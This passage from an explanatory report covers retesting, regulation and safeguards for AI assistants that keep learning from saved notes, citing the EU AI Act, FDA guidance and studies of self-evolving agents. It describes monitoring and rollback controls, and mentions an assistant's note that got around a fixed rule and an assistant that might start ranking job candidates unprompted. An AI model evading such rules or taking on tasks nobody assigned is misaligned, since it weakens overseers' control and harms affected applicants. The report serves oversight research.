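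Doubling the tolerated error cuts the testing to one-eighth, because the number of test tasks per task of work is 27s²d/m³. In a year of 25,000 tasks, the office would run about 6,700 test tasks for a tolerance of 1 point and about 830 for a tolerance of 2 points. The second figure is rough because each test would have only about 220 tasks and might reveal only two mistakes.

Scheduled tests alone would be slow to reveal a sudden change. If the mistake rate jumped to 3% just after a test, the assistant would make about 100 mistakes before the next one. So the office also runs its cumulative-sum alarm on a random tenth of the work, which would detect the jump after about 1,260 tasks, when the assistant would have made about 38 mistakes. The office still needs the scheduled tests because an alarm designed for a rise to 3% would seldom detect steady drift, which at the assumed speed would raise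 the rate from 1% to only 1.33% between tests.

| Invented trigger | What the office does |
|---|---|
| 3,300 tasks since the last full test, or four months | Runs a full test of 900 tasks based on recent work, with learning switched off |
| The alarm goes off | Reads the mistakes behind it that day, and runs a full test unless one faulty note explains them |
| 300 new notes since the last full test | Runs 400 probes with the new notes and without them, and a full test if the net change exceeds two standard errors |
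| A new model version | Runs a full test before staff rely on it, and starts a new record |
| A new permission or kind of task | Runs 300 tests of that kind first |
| A severe act | Withdraws the permission involved, and replays the case with and without the notes |

The limit of 300 notes comes from the earlier sandbox example, where copies that saved more than that in a month went wrong far more often. For a new kind of task, 300 tests without a failure would put the failure rate below 1% by the rule of three. Only a full test restarts the count of 3,300 tasks, because the smaller checks cover too little of the work.

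The drift rate is the least certain number in the schedule, because the office has only assumed it. The office could begin to judge whether that assumption was reasonable after the fourth of these 900-task tests. By then, steady drift at the assumed rate would have moved the mistake rate by 1 percentage point since the first test, which is about twice the standard error of the difference between two such tests.

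### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers systems that keep learning. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as medical devices. Before releasing such a system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements.

Under Article 43(4) of the Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), explains that a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or changes its intended purpose. The paper received support or input from CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft.

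According to Recital 128, learning after release doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified the changes in advance and the conformity assessment covered them. CERRE interprets this as allowing the system's performance to change as it learns, within the limits the provider assessed. These limits resemble Barez's drift bound, except that the provider chooses them.

A provider therefore has a reason to define the first assessment broadly, since that leaves more room for later changes, but it then has more to assess at the start. This is manageable for a narrow tool that retrains on the same kind of data every year, but much harder for an assistant whose changes depend on what its users ask.

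In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department then feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, adds video analysis, and uses it to decide on promotions. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. CERRE is less sure about cases where the department only retrains the tool on the latest year of applications or adjusts the scoring weights through the vendor's settings, or where the vendor replaces the underlying model. Any of these could change how the tool performs or whom it favours. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

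Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A hiring tool could create such a feedback loop by learning from the careers of people it had helped to select, because it would have no data on how the people it rejected might have done.

At the end of 2026, providers do not yet have to meet these duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If learning alone doesn't count as a change of design,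 a recruitment tool released in 2026 could keep learning for years without having to meet the requirements.

The office assistant isn't high-risk while it handles email and meetings. If the firm used it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the firm would become the provider of a high-risk system. The position is less clear if personnel staff only ask it to summarise CVs. CERRE points out that an agent might take up high-risk work without anyone deciding this, and that the Act's rule on changes of purpose is poorly suited to such cases. For example, an assistant that has recorded that a manager prefers short lists might start ranking candidates unprompted.

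### Other rules and company frameworks

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published by the European Commission in July 2025, asks developers of the most advanced models to run lighter tests at set points, which they can define by time, computing power or user access. Developers also have to state the conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. They have to update their report on a model if its capabilities, propensities or uses change materially, or after a serious incident. Reports on their most capable models need updating at least every six months, with exceptions that include a model that hasn't changed. These triggers could apply to a model that learns, but the code expects one report per model, which fits poorly if thousands of copies diverge.

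Under guidance from December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test and install them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The guidance covers automatic changes as well as manual ones, so it allows for devices that change between releases. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a proposal by Vokinger and colleagues to go further by monitoring medical devices after approval and running standard tests on them while they learn.

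European aviation guidance has been more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covered only models that do not change after approval, and left models that keep learning while in use for later work.

The first versions of the leading AI companies' safety frameworks also assumed that models change through training by the developer. They tied new evaluations to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In 2023, OpenAI planned new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Anthropic whenever it quadrupled. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate after every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set three-month intervals to allow for progress in fine-tuning. All three companies have since revised their frameworks, so these multiples are not current requirements.

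Saving notes uses no training compute, so an assistant's notes would never trigger a retest under a threshold based on training compute. But in Zhao and colleagues' tests, notes from harmless tasks made all seven models less safe. A framework for assistants with memory therefore needs a trigger for retesting based on what they store.

Barez argues that governance depends on a line between development and deployment, and that learning after release blurs this line. Nobody can say whether a model becomes a new version after a million interactions or ten million. He wants evaluation reports to state how long their results remain valid, as the office does with its 3,300 tasks.

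### Freezing the assistant or approving its updates

A developer can reduce the need for new tests by limiting what the system can learn. A completely frozen system does not drift, but it repeats mistakes however often users correct it. In the office, staff would have to remind the assistant in every session who works in Singapore.

Holding updates for approval keeps some of the benefit of learning. If the assistant proposes five notes a day, a staff member can read them in a few minutes. That person could still approve several notes that are harmless on their own but misleading in combination. The assistant would also keep making a mistake until someone approved the correction.

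Automatic checks are faster, but writing one that identifies good updates is hard. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested self-evolving agents, which keep written lessons from experience. The agents traded in simulations that used some market data from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Each agent had five chances to revise its memories or skills, while the underlying model stayed the same. After each chance, the researchers froze a copy of the agent and tested it on episodes that the agent could not learn from.

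In one experiment the agent proposed several versions of its skill document at each step. The researchers compared an open acceptance policy with a safeguarded one that checked candidates for improvement and for regressions:

| Result on unseen episodes | Open | Safeguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Missed improvements | 0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that helped | 9.3% | 29.5% |
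| Helpful candidates that the policy selected | 52.9% | 41.9% |
| Agreement between the selection test and later results | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The safeguards halved the share of harmful updates, but they didn't make the selection test better at predicting later results. Lin and colleagues conclude that the safeguards worked mainly by accepting fewer updates. The 0% for missed improvements overstates how well the open policy did, since that policy still picked only about half of the helpful candidates.

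In this case, the safeguards were worth the improvements they missed. Agents with safeguards did better on familiar and unfamiliar episodes, kept more of what they had learned, and adapted better to changed rules. The gain on unfamiliar episodes, 1.42 points on the benchmark's scale, was larger than the gain any of the main methods achieved over an agent that learned nothing. An office can expect a similar trade-off, though not the same percentages, if its own checks are as poor at telling good updates from bad ones.

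In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues measured how much of one skill agents lost while learning three unrelated ones, and found that most of the loss came from a few runs. With a method called SkillOpt, performance fell in 20.8% of runs, compared with 23.6% for an agent that learned nothing, but the average loss was larger, at 1.45 points compared with 0.93. The worst tenth of runs accounted for about 87% of the loss with SkillOpt and about 81% for the agent that learned nothing, so chance in the markets, rather than learning, probably explains much of this concentration.

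Even so, a developer needs to try many copies before release. If one copy in ten goes badly wrong, a trial of ten copies has about a one-in-three chance of including no bad ones. The office has only one copy, so it could not tell from a good average result whether its own copy was bad.

### Rolling back and limiting how far it can go

If a bad update gets through, the office can restore an earlier snapshot. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose circuit-breakers that pause learning or roll it back when a monitor detects that a system is becoming unpredictable or moving towards behaviour that nobody has studied. Rolling back would delete the good notes along with the bad ones. If the office restored the snapshot from the last full test, staff could have to repeat corrections from up to 3,300 tasks.

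Rollback may not remove the problem either. If a wrong note about invoices has already been copied into a shared checklist and another assistant's memory, restoring the first assistant's notes leaves both copies in place, and the assistant may learn the error again from the checklist. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing information that has spread this way or on testing agents after learning resumes. They point out that an attacker needs only one route to succeed, while a repair has to cover every place where the bad information could become active again. The office should therefore search for copies before it restores a snapshot, and repeat the failed case after the assistant has been learning again for a while.

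A limit on how far a system can move from its tested state can stop learning before a rollback becomes necessary. Within that limit, the system learns freely. Since distance doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, the assistants that improve most could be among the first to stop. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a similar measure, gated adaptation, which prevents a system from accumulating experience beyond the period over which anyone can predict it reliably. The office assistant would stop saving notes after 3,300 tasks and start again once it had passed its next test. If the test was late, the assistant would learn nothing in the meantime, even if the firm had just changed its rules.

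### A protected core

Another option is to keep some parts of a system fixed and let the rest learn. Barez suggests separating stable components, which hold the safety behaviour, from plastic ones, which learn from use. Chan compares this with the philosopher W. V. Quine's web of beliefs, in which beliefs at the edge change easily with experience, while those at the centre, such as the rules of logic, are strongly supported and change much less readily. She asks whether developers could build a core of beliefs that never change, perhaps by adapting existing methods for limiting forgetting.

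Current models have no such boundary in their weights, and Chan cites research suggesting that skills depend on a broad foundation and are hard to isolate. Barez also proposes checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal survive each batch of updates. If 50 features produced refusals, a program could check those 50 instead of testing a huge number of prompts. Researchers don't yet have mature tools for tracking such features as a model learns.

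The separation is easier in a system that learns through notes. The office can put its firmest rules in standing instructions that the assistant can't edit, and let it save notes about everything else. But a note can still get around a fixed rule, as the note that counted contractors as staff did. The core can also contain mistakes, which would persist through every later correction. Chan asks how developers would ensure that it contains the right beliefs.

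### Updates that shrink differences

Pacchiardi and colleagues also recommend contractive update rules, which make long-term behaviour easier to predict. If two copies in states z and z′ have the same experience e, a contractive rule U brings them closer together:

distance between U(z, e) and U(z′, e) ≤ k × distance between z and z′, where k is less than 1

Learning can shrink the differences between copies of a system, unlike chaos, in which small differences grow. Suppose an assistant updates how often it asks before moving a meeting by multiplying its old rate by 0.9 and adding 0.1 if the latest feedback favoured asking. One copy starts at 90% and another at 50%. With identical feedback, the 40-point gap shrinks to about 5 points after 20 updates, so a forecaster no longer needs to know exactly where each copy started.

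Copies that receive different feedback can still end up behaving differently, so the forecaster has to predict the feedback. The rule also weakens the influence of earlier feedback. After 20 more pieces, the first has only about 12% of its original influence, which helps if it was misleading but not if it was an important instruction that the manager gave only once.

Developers can also choose what drives a system's learning. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, a system that seeks out novelty is more sensitive to small differences but visits states that testers would otherwise never see. One that avoids surprises is more stable but may settle into a habit that is hard to change. They acknowledge that all these measures are voluntary and market pressure won't lead every developer to adopt them.

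### Why a frozen assistant still goes out of date

Freezing an assistant preserves its behaviour, but the correct behaviour can change. Suppose the firm introduces a rule that large invoices, which make up 4% of the work, need a second signature. A frozen assistant that was never given the rule gets all of them wrong, so its overall mistake rate rises from 1% to about 5%. If the office reruns its original 2,000 tests, the result will still be about 1%, because neither the assistant nor the answer key has changed. The schedule therefore calls for test tasks based on recent work and scored by current rules.

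The change can also come from another AI system. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another monitors patients' vital signs afterwards. The second program uses the first one's risk classes to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first program's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second program hasn't changed, but it may now perform worse because "high risk" refers to a different group of patients.

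Neither program, judged separately, has had a substantial modification, but the risk to patients may have changed. CERRE says the relevant rules in the AI Act are those on monitoring after release and on cooperation between suppliers, but that it remains unclear how to apply "substantial modification" to connected systems. An office whose assistant exchanges messages with a supplier's agent should test the assistant again when that agent is updated.

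AI systems cannot yet be relied on to adapt to change by learning. Lin and colleagues let agents learn a market pattern over three episodes, then changed the pattern for two more. No method revised its old rule reliably enough to produce a statistically significant improvement. Two episodes are not much to learn from, and an office can tell its assistant about a new signature rule directly. The office should still test the assistant on a few large invoices afterwards, because an old note about how to approve them may remain in its memory.
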